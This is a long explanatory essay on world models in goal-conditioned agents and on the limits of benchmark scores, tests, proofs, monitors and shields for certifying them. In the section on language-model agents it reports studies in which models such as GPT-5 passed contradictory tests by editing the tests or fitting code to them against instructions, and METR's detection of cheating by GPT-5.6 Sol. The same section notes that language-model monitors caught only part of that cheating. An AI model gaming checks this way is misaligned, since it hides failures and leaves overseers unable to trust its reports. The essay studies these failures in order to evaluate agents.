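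In their original form, these goals list every possible order of successes and failures, which is 1,024 sequences for ten attempts and about 10^30 for a hundred. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) showed that goals with only two sequences are enough. For example, the robot might first choose between one successful grab and three failures in a row, then between one success and four failures in a row. With p = 0.3, an optimal robot prefers the failures in the first case (0.343 against 0.3) and the success in the second (0.3 against 0.240). These two choices place p between 0.276 and 0.318. If δ is below one half, the error of this method falls roughly as (log m)/m, where m is the number of attempts, compared with 1/√m for the bound above.

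### Agents that look one step ahead

An agent that only has to achieve goals at the next step can be optimal without having a world model. Richens and colleagues prove this using environments in which all actions have the same consequences. Every choice is then optimal whatever the probabilities of those consequences are, so the probabilities can't be inferred from the agent's choices.

They call such agents myopic. GenZ-LTL is myopic only in a broader sense, since its policy may take hundreds of steps to reach its current subgoal. Neither result settles whether a policy like GenZ-LTL's contains a world model, because the main theorem gives no useful bound for goals with a single subgoal, and the result on myopic agents covers only the next step. Given the two-button goals, GenZ-LTL would presumably press the same button for every k, since k affects only what comes later.

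### Extracting a model from imperfect agents

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, from 500 to 10,000 random steps. At every depth and every level of experience, the agents failed completely on some goals, so δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing.

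The estimates were still good on average. With goals up to depth 50, the mean error was 0.157 for agents with 500 steps of experience and 0.034 for those with 10,000. Goals deeper than 50 helped little, and at depth 600 the error for the most experienced agents was still 0.031. Most of the remaining error was probably in the agents' own knowledge. An agent with 10,000 steps spread over 100 combinations of state and action tries each about 100 times, and estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries typically leaves an error of about 0.03.

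However, these model-based agents each built an explicit model from experience and planned with it, although the extraction procedure had access only to their choices. The experiment is good evidence that the procedure can recover a model from imperfect behavior, but it doesn't test whether an agent such as LTL2Action, which is trained without an explicit model, acquires a model anyway.

### Random choices, hidden states and uneven skill

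Cifuentes extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random. Their failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that chose between the buttons by coin toss would achieve at least half of the best possible success rate, and its choices would reveal nothing about the environment. The guarantee is also weaker. For p = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.34 with ten attempts and 0.07 with a hundred, compared with 0.15 and 0.05 for deterministic agents.

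The extension also covers environments that the agent can observe only partly, even if all states look the same to it. Cifuentes explains this surprising result by noting that the goals refer to the hidden states, and that after the first action the agent can do as well as possible by moving at random. It has unlimited time, so it will reach the shelf and grab often enough by accident. It only needs to know which option is likelier, and it may achieve the goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent could be optimal without knowing the environment. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking longer might make the theorem false. This matters for specification-conditioned agents because they train with discounted rewards and in episodes with time limits.

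Another difficulty is that real agents are better at some things than at others. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a deterministic agent whose actions depend only on the goal and the current state cannot keep a fixed failure rate below 1 at every depth unless it is optimal. This is plausible because shortfalls compound. An agent that does 95% as well as possible at each of 50 independent stages does only about 8% as well as possible overall.

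Lu and colleagues therefore require competence only on goals that isolate a single transition. If δ is below 0.5 on those goals, the error for that transition is at most

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + p(1 − p) × δ / (1 − 2δ),

where n is the number of attempts in their procedure. For p = 0.3, δ = 0.1 and ten attempts, this comes to 0.08, about half the original bound. But the second term does not shrink with more attempts, so the bound never falls below 0.026.

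An evaluator could thus certify a robot for grabbing parcels but not for using the lift, which is more useful than a single verdict on everything it does. However, the certification algorithm takes the true transition probability as an input and checks whether the agent's choices are consistent with it. An evaluator can therefore use the algorithm only to check an agent's knowledge of transitions that someone has already measured.

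### Recovering the dynamics from value functions

Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, start from an agent's value estimates instead of its choices. A Q-value, Q(s, a, g), is the discounted reward that the agent expects for goal g if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

Q(s, a, g) = the sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s′, g) + γV(s′, g)],

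where r is the reward for arriving in s′, V is the value of continuing from there and γ is the discount factor. In ordinary Q-learning, the environment fixes P and the algorithm adjusts Q until the two sides agree. In P-learning, the method of Letcher and colleagues, Q stays fixed and the algorithm adjusts P.

Each goal gives one equation for the same unknown probabilities, and one goal is often too few. Suppose an action could lead to either of two squares, each ten steps from the parcel. The action's Q-value for reaching the parcel is the same whichever square it leads to, so we can't use that value to tell which one it is. If the hammer is closer to one of the squares, we can tell from the Q-value for reaching the hammer.

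Letcher and colleagues prove that, in finite environments with random outcomes, having one goal per state is enough for almost all reward functions. If outcomes are deterministic, a single goal is enough for almost all reward functions, although a plain reward for reaching one square can be an exception.

Fewer goals often worked in practice. In a grid of four rooms with 68 squares, one goal gave an exact model when moves were deterministic and the researchers had added random noise to the rewards. When wind sometimes pushed the agent sideways, models from four goals produced plans within about 1% of the best return. Here the researchers had restricted the procedure to models in which each move could lead only to a neighboring square or leave the agent in place. When some squares teleported the agent to another room, 20 goals were enough.

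A model recovered from too few goals can be dangerous to plan with, because it can match every value the agent has learned and still be wrong about where an action leads. *Extracting World Models From Q-values* describes an experiment in another four-room grid with 68 states. Forty goals gave an exact model, which the agent could use to reach its target by the shortest safe route around a forbidden square. With 35 goals the agent's behavior was suboptimal, and with 30 it was dangerous.

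Letcher and colleagues also trained agents to move the fingertip of Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, to four positions. The agents' Q-values were inaccurate, with a normalized squared error of 0.57, but the error of the recovered model was only 0.00012. Policies trained entirely inside this model were nearly optimal on three new goals, including one that required certain joint velocities, although the training goals had involved only positions. Across 42 network sizes, agents with higher returns almost always yielded more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between return and model error.

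Some of this accuracy may come from the extraction procedure, which fits a smooth network that initially predicts almost no change in the state. This is a good first guess when each step changes little. In MountainCar, where a weak engine must get a car up a hill, Letcher and colleagues compared an agent trained on positions with one trained on velocities. The two recovered models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. The researchers take this as a sign that agents with very different objectives can encode similar models, but using the same procedure for both agents could also produce similar errors. The Reacher results suggest that the procedure is not the whole explanation, since it gave worse models for weaker agents.

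An agent may also contain a model without using it. The Reacher agent had no policy for reaching a joint velocity until the researchers extracted the model and ran a planning algorithm on it. Similarly, a policy that handles one subgoal at a time might contain enough information to predict where each conveyor belt leads, but not use that information when choosing a belt.

### From a benchmark score to the theorem

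A high benchmark score does not satisfy the theorem's main condition, because the score is an average and δ is a maximum over all goals. An agent that always succeeds on 99 of 100 achievable tasks and never on the last has an average of 99% but a δ of 1, so the bound divides by zero and guarantees nothing. Even success on all 100 tasks would not establish a failure rate for the many goals outside the suite.

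A success rate also doesn't compare the agent with the best possible policy, as δ does. In an environment with random outcomes, a 60% success rate may be close to the best possible rate or far below it. Computing the best possible rate requires the true transition probabilities, and an evaluator who has those can extract a model from the agent's choices and compare it with them.

The tasks in current benchmarks also differ from the theorem's goals. The formulas for ZoneEnv refer to colors rather than exact states and actions, and the unfamiliar ones in SpecRLBench have only five subgoals. Even if an agent performed perfectly on every possible goal of depth 5, the theorem would guarantee an estimate of a transition probability of 0.3 only to within 0.32. Greater depth alone isn't enough, because a long formula can still require few decisions. The formulas in ConveyorWorldSimple had up to 32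 subgoals, but each formula required only one choice between two belts, so an agent needs very little knowledge of the environment to get a perfect score.

Broad success can still be good evidence of a world model, even if it isn't proof. The theorem doesn't require competence on every goal, because its proof uses only a small set of paired choices for each transition. In both sets of experiments, extraction worked even though the agents or their training goals violated the theorems' assumptions. An agent with no information about the consequences of its actions would be very unlikely to switch at the right k for hundreds of transitions by chance.

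This argument is most convincing for tasks that make the agent weigh uncertain outcomes against each other. It is much weaker for LetterWorld and the standard ZoneEnv, where heading for the current target nearly always works. The supporting experiments also use small worlds, and Letcher and colleagues have not tested whether P-learning scales to very large finite environments.

The theorem also concerns new goals in the same environment. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to a changed environment requires strictly more knowledge, including causal relations that the transition probabilities do not determine. An accurate model of a warehouse therefore does not guarantee that an agent will succeed after someone rebuilds it.

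### The same model can serve different goals

Richens and colleagues compare their result with two better-known problems. Planning produces a policy from a model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a policy and a model. Their procedure infers the model from a policy and a goal, so it assumes that the agent is competently pursuing the goal in its instructions.

If that assumption is wrong, the estimate can be wrong. Suppose the robot has learned to avoid red buttons, so it presses green from k = 1 on, although its choices would otherwise reflect the correct 30% chance of a successful grab. The procedure then estimates that chance as 10%. This does not contradict the theorem, because at k = 1 the robot accepts a 15% chance of success when it could have had 85%, a failure rate of about 82%. But an evaluator who saw only the choices could not tell whether the robot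 had the wrong probability or an unwanted preference.

Conversely, an accurate model doesn't show which goal the agent will pursue in a new building, since driving to lamps takes the same knowledge of aisles and shelves as driving to parcels.

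## Do agents built on large language models show the same gap?

Agents built on large language models can also pass a check without doing the task as stated. For these agents, the task and the check are usually separate, whereas in LetterWorld or ZoneEnv a single formula is both the instruction and the basis for the score. A user describes the task in prose, such as "write a function that returns the largest number in a list", and an automatic checker scores the result.

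For programming tasks, the checker is often a test suite, which checks the program's outputs on chosen inputs. It is a partial specification because it accepts any program that gives the right outputs on those inputs. If the only test is that [5, 3, 7] gives 7, a program that returns the last number in the list passes, even if the task was to return the largest. A proof checker can cover all inputs, but it verifies only the properties someone wrote down.

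Some language-model agents never see the tests that check their work, while others can read or edit them. A robot in ZoneEnv has no action that changes its labeling function or automaton, so it cannot interfere with its own scoring.

### Tests that contradict the task

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes the tests in existing programming tasks so that they contradict the prose description. In the "one-off" version, one expected output is wrong, such as f(2) = 5 when the description implies 4. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require both values. No program that follows the description can pass, so the pass rate measures how often an agent satisfies the tests instead of following the description.

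ImpossibleBench changed the tests for 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems in open-source Python projects, and 103 shorter tasks from LiveCodeBench, so that the tests contradicted the task descriptions. The one-off version changes a test's expected result to a wrong one, while the conflicting version adds a test that contradicts an existing one. The agents could edit the test files, but their instructions were to leave them unchanged and to stop and report any test that contradicted the description. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. GPT-5 and other models passed by changing the tests or by writing code that fit the tests but didn't do what the task required.

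GPT-5's pass rate on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks depended heavily on the wording of the instructions, falling from 92% with loose instructions to 1% with the strictest. The loosest instructions were to follow the description and pass all the tests, which was impossible, so an agent that passed was at least obeying half of them. But the next-loosest version didn't mention passing the tests, and GPT-5 still passed more than 85% of the tasks. On the original tasks, the wording made no statistically significant difference, so this effect would not have shown up in ordinary scores.

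This failure differs from GenZ-LTL's at the conveyor belts, where the network lacked information about the last subgoal. GPT-5 had both the description and the tests, and its 1% rate under strict instructions suggests that it could recognize the conflict between them in most of the LiveCodeBench tasks. It did not always follow the same one of the two specifications.

Letting the agents end a task by flagging it for a human also helped. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, this lowered GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and that of o3, another OpenAI model, from 49% to 12%. The effect was much smaller for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests brought the rates close to zero, but the agents then solved fewer of the original tasks.

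Some of the changed tests had faults that Zhong and colleagues did not intend. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which reuses the benchmark, leaves out 54 of 348 one-off and 66 of 348 conflicting SWE-bench tasks because their test files were broken (for example, they did not compile). If the same files were broken in the original experiment, GPT-5's rate on the remaining tasks would be 72% to 90% for the one-off version and 43% to 67% for the conflicting one. The exact rates are uncertain, but they are high across both ranges.

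*SpecBench* (2026) uses tasks that an agent can complete honestly. It compares an agent's pass rates on validation tests and on held-out tests that the agent never sees. The held-out tests combine features that the description requires, such as joining two database tables and then grouping and filtering the result. This difference is the benchmark's "reward hacking gap", but an honest programmer's code could also show one. If each feature works 98% of the time and failures are independent, a test that combines five features passes about 90% of the time.

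### A time horizon of 11 hours or 270

Cheating can also make it hard to measure what a model can do. In June, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies the task disallowed. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

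| How METR counts detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is far beyond the range in which its tasks give reliable results, and leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several informative long tasks. The standard method also treats a model that cheated on a task as if it could not have solved the task honestly, although no one observed that.

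All three figures also depend on METR detecting the cheating, which can be difficult. The language models that Zhong and colleagues used as monitors caught only 42% to 65% of the cheating on their SWE-bench tasks. *ImpossibleBench* avoids this problem because every pass is a violation, but its tasks have no honest way to pass.

METR concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had the right to review the post, but METR reports changing no conclusions as a result.

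### Tests that reject correct solutions

A checker can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description for 59.4% of the 138.

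In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that the description did not specify. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a correct solution with a different function name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not include. One task came from a code change that fixed three bugs, but its description covered only one of them.

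The flawed problems make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, even if all the problems outside the audit are sound. An agent that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84%. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room to measure real improvement.

Success on tasks with flawed tests can reflect what a model remembers as well as how well it follows the task description. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it knew of the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI also found that all the leading models it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the task descriptions from memory.

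OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some tests reject correct work and others let incomplete fixes pass, so a score could be too high or too low, and no single correction would fix it.

### Proofs of too little

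A formal proof can cover inputs that no test includes, but it is only as informative as the property it proves. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) examined programs that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. They used an existing generation method and gave the model ten attempts at each of 164 short problems.

The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, a statement about the output that must hold for every permitted input. The verifier still checked properties such as termination for these programs, but it had no general claim about the output to prove. This is similar to giving a robot the formula "true", which every trace satisfies.

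Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to a definition in the separate specification. Some of the others may still be correct, and may even have strong postconditions, because a postcondition can state a requirement directly. Vempaty and colleagues also note that the method's example prompt contained no postconditions. They criticize summarizing such methods by the verifier's acceptance rate alone.

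Their own system requires every program to include a reference to the specification, but 11.5% of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of problems and 14.8% failed on another. A weak specification can cause this. For example, if the specification accepts any non-negative number as the maximum of a list, a program that returns 0 for [5, 3, 7] passes verification. Some hidden tests may also be wrong, as OpenAI's audits suggest, so a failed test does not prove that the specification was at fault.

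Manual checks have also found weak specifications. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) reports that, in a small sample of successfully verified programs, roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. The programs satisfied these specifications, so the models had solved valid tasks that differed from the intended ones.

The risk is greater when a model writes the specification for code that already exists. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested this on 1,403 C programs. Incorrect code could pass verification because the model wrote a specification that was too weak or repeated the code's mistakes. Better prompts did not fully solve the problem.

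### What monitors see in a successful robot

Vision-language-action policies are large neural networks that take camera images and a prose instruction and output a robot's movements. Benchmarks usually score them by whether the objects end up in the right place. In *ManiGuard*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a second score. They wrote safety requirements for 200 simulated household tasks in LTLf, a version of LTL for finite traces. An automaton follows each episode and records violations without intervening.

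In one group of tasks, the robot must close a jar before lifting it. If the benchmark checks only the final state, a robot that lifts the open jar and finishes the task still counts as successful. Across the four policies that Peng and colleagues trained on safe demonstrations, 6% to 21% of successful episodes violated the safety formula. Two of these policies had similar success rates (32.0% and 31.8%) but violated the formula in 23.8% and 17.5% of all episodes.

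The monitors also showed that a policy can have a low violation rate without doing the task. Before this training, three policies avoided violations in 78% to 83% of episodes but completed at most 1.8% of the tasks. In between half and four fifths of their safe episodes, the robot never touched a relevant object. This is another case of vacuous satisfaction. The jar requirement allows it by using "weak until", which bans lifting until the jar is closed but doesn't require the robot ever to close it. With the ordinary "until", a robot that did nothing would violate the requirement.

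To separate caution from inactivity, Peng and colleagues split the violation rate into two factors:

P(violation) = P(contact) × P(violation given contact).

Training the π0.5 policy raised the share of episodes with contact from 41% to 84% and lowered the violation rate among those episodes from 54% to 21%, so the overall violation rate fell from about 22% to about 18%. For SmolVLA, violations also became less common among episodes with contact, but the robot made contact so much more often that the overall rate rose from 16.8% to 37.3%.

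*SAFEMANIP* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer measure for conditional requirements. One formula, for example, requires a robot that has grasped an object to hold it stably until release. The measure divides the number of violations by the number of times the condition occurs, so a robot gets no credit for never grasping anything. After a violation, the monitor restarts once the robot recovers, so it can count repeated violations in one episode. In the paper's tests of seven robot models, higher task success did not necessarily mean safer execution.

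Even the final state can be misleading if the benchmark stops as soon as it looks right. *SPECOLA* (2026) describes a rerun of 47 successful episodes in which a robot had to place two mugs. The researchers let the policy continue for one more second, and the goal held throughout in only 16 episodes. In one episode, a mug touched the plate while still in the gripper, and the robot then lifted it again. The benchmark was in effect scoring "eventually at the goal", but its designers probably wanted the mugs to stay there.

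### What carries over from the small agents

Scores have the same logical limits for both kinds of agent, regardless of the network's size or how it learned. A pass shows only that the checker accepted the result, a conditional requirement can hold because its condition never occurs, and an average depends on the mix of tasks.

The explanations for particular scores apply less well to language-model agents. None of the language-model setups above supplies a tracker, so the agent must track what remains itself. GenZ-LTL's training can also cover every subgoal in ZoneEnv, which helps explain its success on long formulas. Nobody can list what a model trained on much of the public internet has covered, and OpenAI's audit shows that it is hard even to establish that a programming task is new to the model.

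Either kind of agent may fail to use a requirement given in its input, as SemLTL's trouble with planning ahead illustrates. Peng and colleagues trained three robot policies with the safety requirement left out, stated in prose, or written as an LTLf formula. On the jar tasks, the prose version raised their scores by 11 to 13 points and the formula by 3 to 8. On stacking tasks, the change ranged from −8 to +2 points with the prose version and from −7 to +2 with the formula.

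Cheating rates are also harder to attribute to the network alone. GPT-5's rate fell from 92% to 1% without any retraining, so the rate reflects the model together with its instructions, its access to the tests and its options for stopping. A ZoneEnv agent has no comparable way to receive advice on how to treat a faulty formula.

It is unclear whether language-model agents share the small agents' myopia. GPT-OSS-20B's detour to a useless key shows that irrelevant objects can attract such an agent, but not whether it neglects later subgoals. The programming and robot experiments don't test this either, because none of them changes only the last step of a task and checks whether the agent's first action also changes.

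## What would justify relying on such an agent for an untrained task?

The most direct evidence comes from testing the agent on the task itself. Even if the formula is new to the agent, an operator with a simulator of the building can run the agent on that exact formula many times before relying on it.

Suppose the agent fails with probability q in each episode and the episodes are independent. The chance of n successes in a row is then (1 − q)^n. The 95% upper bound on q is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

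q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Jackermeier and colleagues ran 512 episodes for each policy and formula. If a policy succeeds in all 512, its failure rate is below about 0.6%, with 95% confidence.

| Episodes, all successful | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 512 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A test with a few failures can still bound the failure rate. For example, five failures in 512 episodes give an observed rate of 1% and an upper bound of about 2%.

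The bound holds only for that policy, that formula and that distribution of starting states. In ZoneEnv, for example, each zone has a radius of 0.4 meters and the centers are at least 1.1 meters apart, so the gap between any two zones is at least 0.3 meters. A perfect score there gives no bound for a floor on which forbidden zones almost touch. The difference can matter, because Guo and colleagues found that every method they tested did worse when they enlarged the zones or added more forbidden ones.

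The robot must also choose its actions the same way it did in the test, either by sampling from the policy's probabilities or by always taking the most likely action. In LetterWorld, Guo and colleagues found that sampling raised both DeepLTL's success rate and its violation rate.

Drawing a new random formula for every episode gives a bound only on the average failure rate over the distribution of formulas, so the agent may still fail every time on a particular formula. If that formula has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being drawn each time, there is a 60% chance that 512 draws never include it.

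### Multiplying success rates

Testing every formula separately soon becomes impractical. An alternative is to test each subgoal and multiply the success rates, which assumes that the successes are independent. Under that assumption, an agent that completes each of ten subgoals 98% of the time would complete all ten about 82% of the time (0.98^10). To reach 95% overall, it would need about 99.5% on each.

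Multiplying the subgoals' success rates gives too high an estimate when one subgoal can end in a state from which the next is hard or impossible. Suppose the robot reaches a hammer 98% of the time from the upper room but never from the lower one. If it ends up in each room half the time after fetching the parcel, its success rate on the hammer is 49%, and its chance of completing all ten subgoals falls from 82% to 41%. The product can also be too low. On ZoneEnv's endless tasks, each visit was safer than expected from the short tasks, probably because the robot could repeat a route that had already worked.

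In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality*, Neary, Samyal and colleagues (2023) replace the assumption of independence with a stricter requirement on each skill. A skill has entry conditions (the states in which it may start), exit conditions (the states in which it should end) and a time limit. The skill must reach an exit state within that limit with probability at least p, whichever entry state it starts from.

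The skills must also fit together. For any two skills, either all or none of the exit states of one must be entry states of the other.

A simplified model of the task then treats each skill as a single action that leads to the next stage with probability p and otherwise causes the whole task to fail. Neary and colleagues prove that the real system completes the task at least as often as this model predicts. A sequence of ten skills that each succeed 98% of the time therefore completes the task at least 81.7% of the time. The skills' successes don't have to be independent, because the 98% holds wherever the previous skill ended.

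One can also use the same model to work backward from the overall requirement. In one example, a robot must cross a labyrinth with at least a 95% chance of success, and it fails if it touches the lava in some of the rooms. A program looks for the lowest success requirements for the individual skills that would still allow some route to reach 95%. It trains a skill that falls short of its requirement, measures the result and recalculates the requirements. Once a skill has used up its training budget, the program caps that skill's requirement at the level it has achieved, so the plan may switch to other rooms.

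*Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Neary, Verginis and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work, already reported that the system avoided parts of the labyrinth for which it could not learn good enough skills. The 2023 version adds an experiment in which the program combined existing skills for a new environment and correctly predicted, without taking any steps there, that they would meet the required probability.

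This guarantee depends on accurate estimates of p, which should describe the worst entry state. Neary and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know this value exactly, so they estimate it from trial runs that start in different entry states. If the robot always gets stuck in a corner that makes up 1% of the entry region, the skill could still score 99% from random starting positions, although its true worst case is zero. If the previous skill tends to end in that corner, the prediction for the whole task will be far too high. The framework also needs someone to define the entry and exit conditions, and a mechanism to detect when the robot has reached an exit state.

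In the building with two conveyor belts, the rule about fitting skills together is useful because it can reveal a design flaw before any skill is trained. "Fetch a parcel" can end in either room, but "fetch a hammer" can start only in the upper one. The skills break the rule because some exit states of the first are entry states of the second and others are not. Splitting the first skill into "fetch the upper parcel" and "fetch the lower parcel" fixes the flaw and lets the planner choose the upper parcel.

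This works only if the designer knows that the lower room has no hammer. If the designer wrongly lists both rooms as entry conditions, only tests that start in the lower room will reveal the mistake.

### Separate skills or a single policy

Neary and colleagues argue that engineers have long made complex systems manageable by building them from parts with clear interfaces and testing each part separately. End-to-end reinforcement learning often produces only a policy and its value estimates, which are hard to verify.

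The statistics support this view. Suppose each of ten different skills succeeds in all of its 512 tests. If their true success rates are p₁ to p₁₀, the chance of this perfect record is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₀)^512.

The product in brackets is the success rate of the whole chain if each skill works equally well wherever the previous one ends. The perfect record therefore limits the chain's failure rate to at most about 0.6%, the same bound that 512 successful runs of the whole chain would give. The same tests also cover these skills in any other order. ZoneEnv has only 32 possible subgoals with one color to reach, so testing each one 512 times would take about 16,000 episodes. Testing each of the roughly 34 million sequences of five such subgoals 512 times would take about 17 billion episodes.

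A tracker is ordinary code that a person can read. GenZ-LTL, which handles one subgoal at a time, had the smallest drop in performance on unfamiliar formulas. Guo and colleagues suggest that generalizing to new LTL tasks is hard because of the many combinations of propositions rather than the structure of the formulas. They add that an agent often can't see the objects that later subgoals refer to, so information about those subgoals may not help it. When they limited the agents' view to half of the environment, GenZ-LTL did better than DeepLTL, which receives the whole sequence of subgoals.

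But this depends on the condition about where the previous skill ends. The robot passes a test of "reach a parcel" by reaching any parcel. If the tests of "reach a hammer" all start in the upper room, both skills can have perfect test records while the robot fails half of its two-step tasks. More tests of the same kind would only make the operator more confident in an incorrect estimate of the success rate.

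This objection rules out relying on tests of isolated skills, but it doesn't rule out building an agent from separate skills, because entry and exit conditions can expose the problem. However, they expose only interactions that someone has thought of or that the tests happen to include. A policy that reads the whole task can learn to handle interactions that nobody wrote down, as StructLTL did with the purple zones in ZoneEnv-NM.

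Separate skills are therefore easier to trust in a building where people know which actions are irreversible. If nobody knows this, a policy that considers the whole task may well perform better, but the operator will need to test whole tasks to find out.

### Monitors and shields

A monitor can provide some protection without requiring trust in the policy. It runs an automaton for the formula alongside the robot, reads each label and raises an alarm when the automaton enters a state from which the formula can no longer become true. For G ¬stairs ("never go onto the stairs"), the alarm comes when the robot is already on the stairs. That is too late to prevent the first violation, but the alarm is still useful for stopping the robot and counting violations.

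A shield intervenes before a violation occurs. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) describe a shield that either gives the agent a list of safe actions or checks the agent's chosen action and replaces it if it is unsafe. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the second arrangement for agents with deep neural networks.

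A program computes the shield in advance from an automaton for the safety formula and a simplified model of the environment. It treats the problem as a game between the robot and the environment. The program marks every state in which the robot has broken the ban, then every state from which the environment could force the robot into a marked state. It repeats the second step until it finds no more states to mark. The shield allows only actions that are certain to keep the robot out of marked states.

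Suppose a robot moves three squares per step and can slow by one square per step. If it brakes now, it will cover two more squares, then one, then stop. The shield must therefore make it brake while the stairs are still at least four squares away. Alshiekh and colleagues make the same point with a car driving toward a cliff.

The guarantee doesn't depend on how well the agent has learned, so it also holds when the agent receives an unfamiliar formula. GenZ-LTL's learned constraint offers no such guarantee. In Guo and colleagues' endless ZoneEnv tasks, GenZ-LTL agents broke a ban in 3% to 7% of episodes, depending on the task.

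However, a shield enforces only the bans it was built for. If a new formula contains other bans, the program has to compute another shield. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) covers shields for safety requirements with parameters.

Shields work for "never" requirements because every violation happens at a definite moment. Alshiekh and colleagues define a safety specification as one where every violating trace has a beginning that no continuation can repair. Traces that violate F hammer ("eventually reach a hammer") have no such beginning. However long the robot has gone without a hammer, it might still reach one in the next step, so no single action violates the formula and could be blocked by a shield. A robot that stands still obeys G ¬stairs but never satisfies F hammer. A shield can even contribute to this failure if the only route to the hammer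 passes too close to the stairs.

Adding a deadline of 75 steps makes "reach a hammer" a safety requirement, because a trace without a hammer in its first 75 steps has permanently violated it. But the deadline doesn't make the requirement easier to enforce in practice. The shield would have to check at every step whether the robot could still reach a hammer in time. Its model would need to include the belts, the contents of the rooms and the robot's speed, and the shield would in effect have to solve the whole task.

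Even for simple bans, a shield needs accurate inputs. If the labeling function misses the stairs, the shield may let the robot drive onto them, while false reports of stairs may lead it to block a safe route. The model of the environment can be coarse, but it must allow for everything that can happen. If the floor can be slippery and the model assumes perfect brakes, the four squares in the example won't be enough. If the model instead allows for every imaginable skid, the shield may forbid most of the aisle.

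### When the robot runs out of time

Timeouts like GenZ-LTL's offer some help with "eventually" requirements. Guo and colleagues tested theirs with the formula

¬yellow U ((blue ∧ green) ∨ magenta),

in layouts where blue and green zones never overlapped but were closer to the robot than the magenta ones. GenZ-LTL usually tried to reach blue and green at once, which was impossible, then timed out and went to magenta. The other methods had no way to switch and often got stuck.

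Switching doesn't violate the formula's bans, because the robot continues to avoid yellow during the failed attempt. But a timeout doesn't prove that a subgoal is impossible. If no subgoal took more than 200 steps in training and the program adds a margin of 50%, the robot gives up after 300 steps. In a building twice as large, it might abandon a parcel that it would have reached after 350. The program also keeps a subgoal on its list of failures for as long as the automaton stays in the same state. If a parked forklift blocks the way to the parcel for five minutes, the robot won't try that subgoal again after the forklift leaves.

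The more serious limitation is that a timeout comes after the mistake. In the lower room, a timeout can alert the operator that the robot has failed to find a hammer, but it can't bring the robot back. Guo and colleagues note that an agent could try other sequences of subgoals if someone reset it in the same environment. In a warehouse, a person might have to carry the robot back to the belts, which is a reasonable safeguard if it happens once a month and the delay does no harm.

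### A warehouse robot with a 96% average

StructLTL averaged 96% on the tasks that can finish in Jackermeier and colleagues' Warehouse environment. The robot there can correct many mistakes, since it can pick up a crate again after dropping it in the wrong place. Now imagine that an operator has a robot with the same average on two-step tasks in ordinary buildings, and wants to use it in the building with the two one-way belts. The new task is

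G ¬stairs ∧ F(parcel ∧ F(tape ∧ F(scale ∧ F hammer))).

The robot must fetch a parcel, then visit the tape, the scale and the hammer, and never go onto the stairs. Both rooms contain a parcel, tape and a scale, but only the upper room has a hammer.

An average of 96% on two-step tasks is compatible with a success rate of 92%, 46% or 0% on the new task. The average corresponds to about 98% per subgoal, which would give 92% on the new task if the extra length were the only difficulty. If the robot ignores the hammer when it chooses a belt and picks one at random, it will succeed 46% of the time. If it always takes the lower belt, it will never succeed.

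A cautious operator would want answers to these questions:

| Question | How to find out | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Does the formula describe the job? | Show example traces to the person who wants the job done, including one where the robot touches the hammer early | Nobody thinks of the trace that matters |
| Are the labels right in this building? | Compare the detector's labels with a person's on recorded drives | Rare errors don't appear in the recordings |
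| Which actions are irreversible? | Study the floor plan, ask the staff and make trial drives | Nobody notices one of them |
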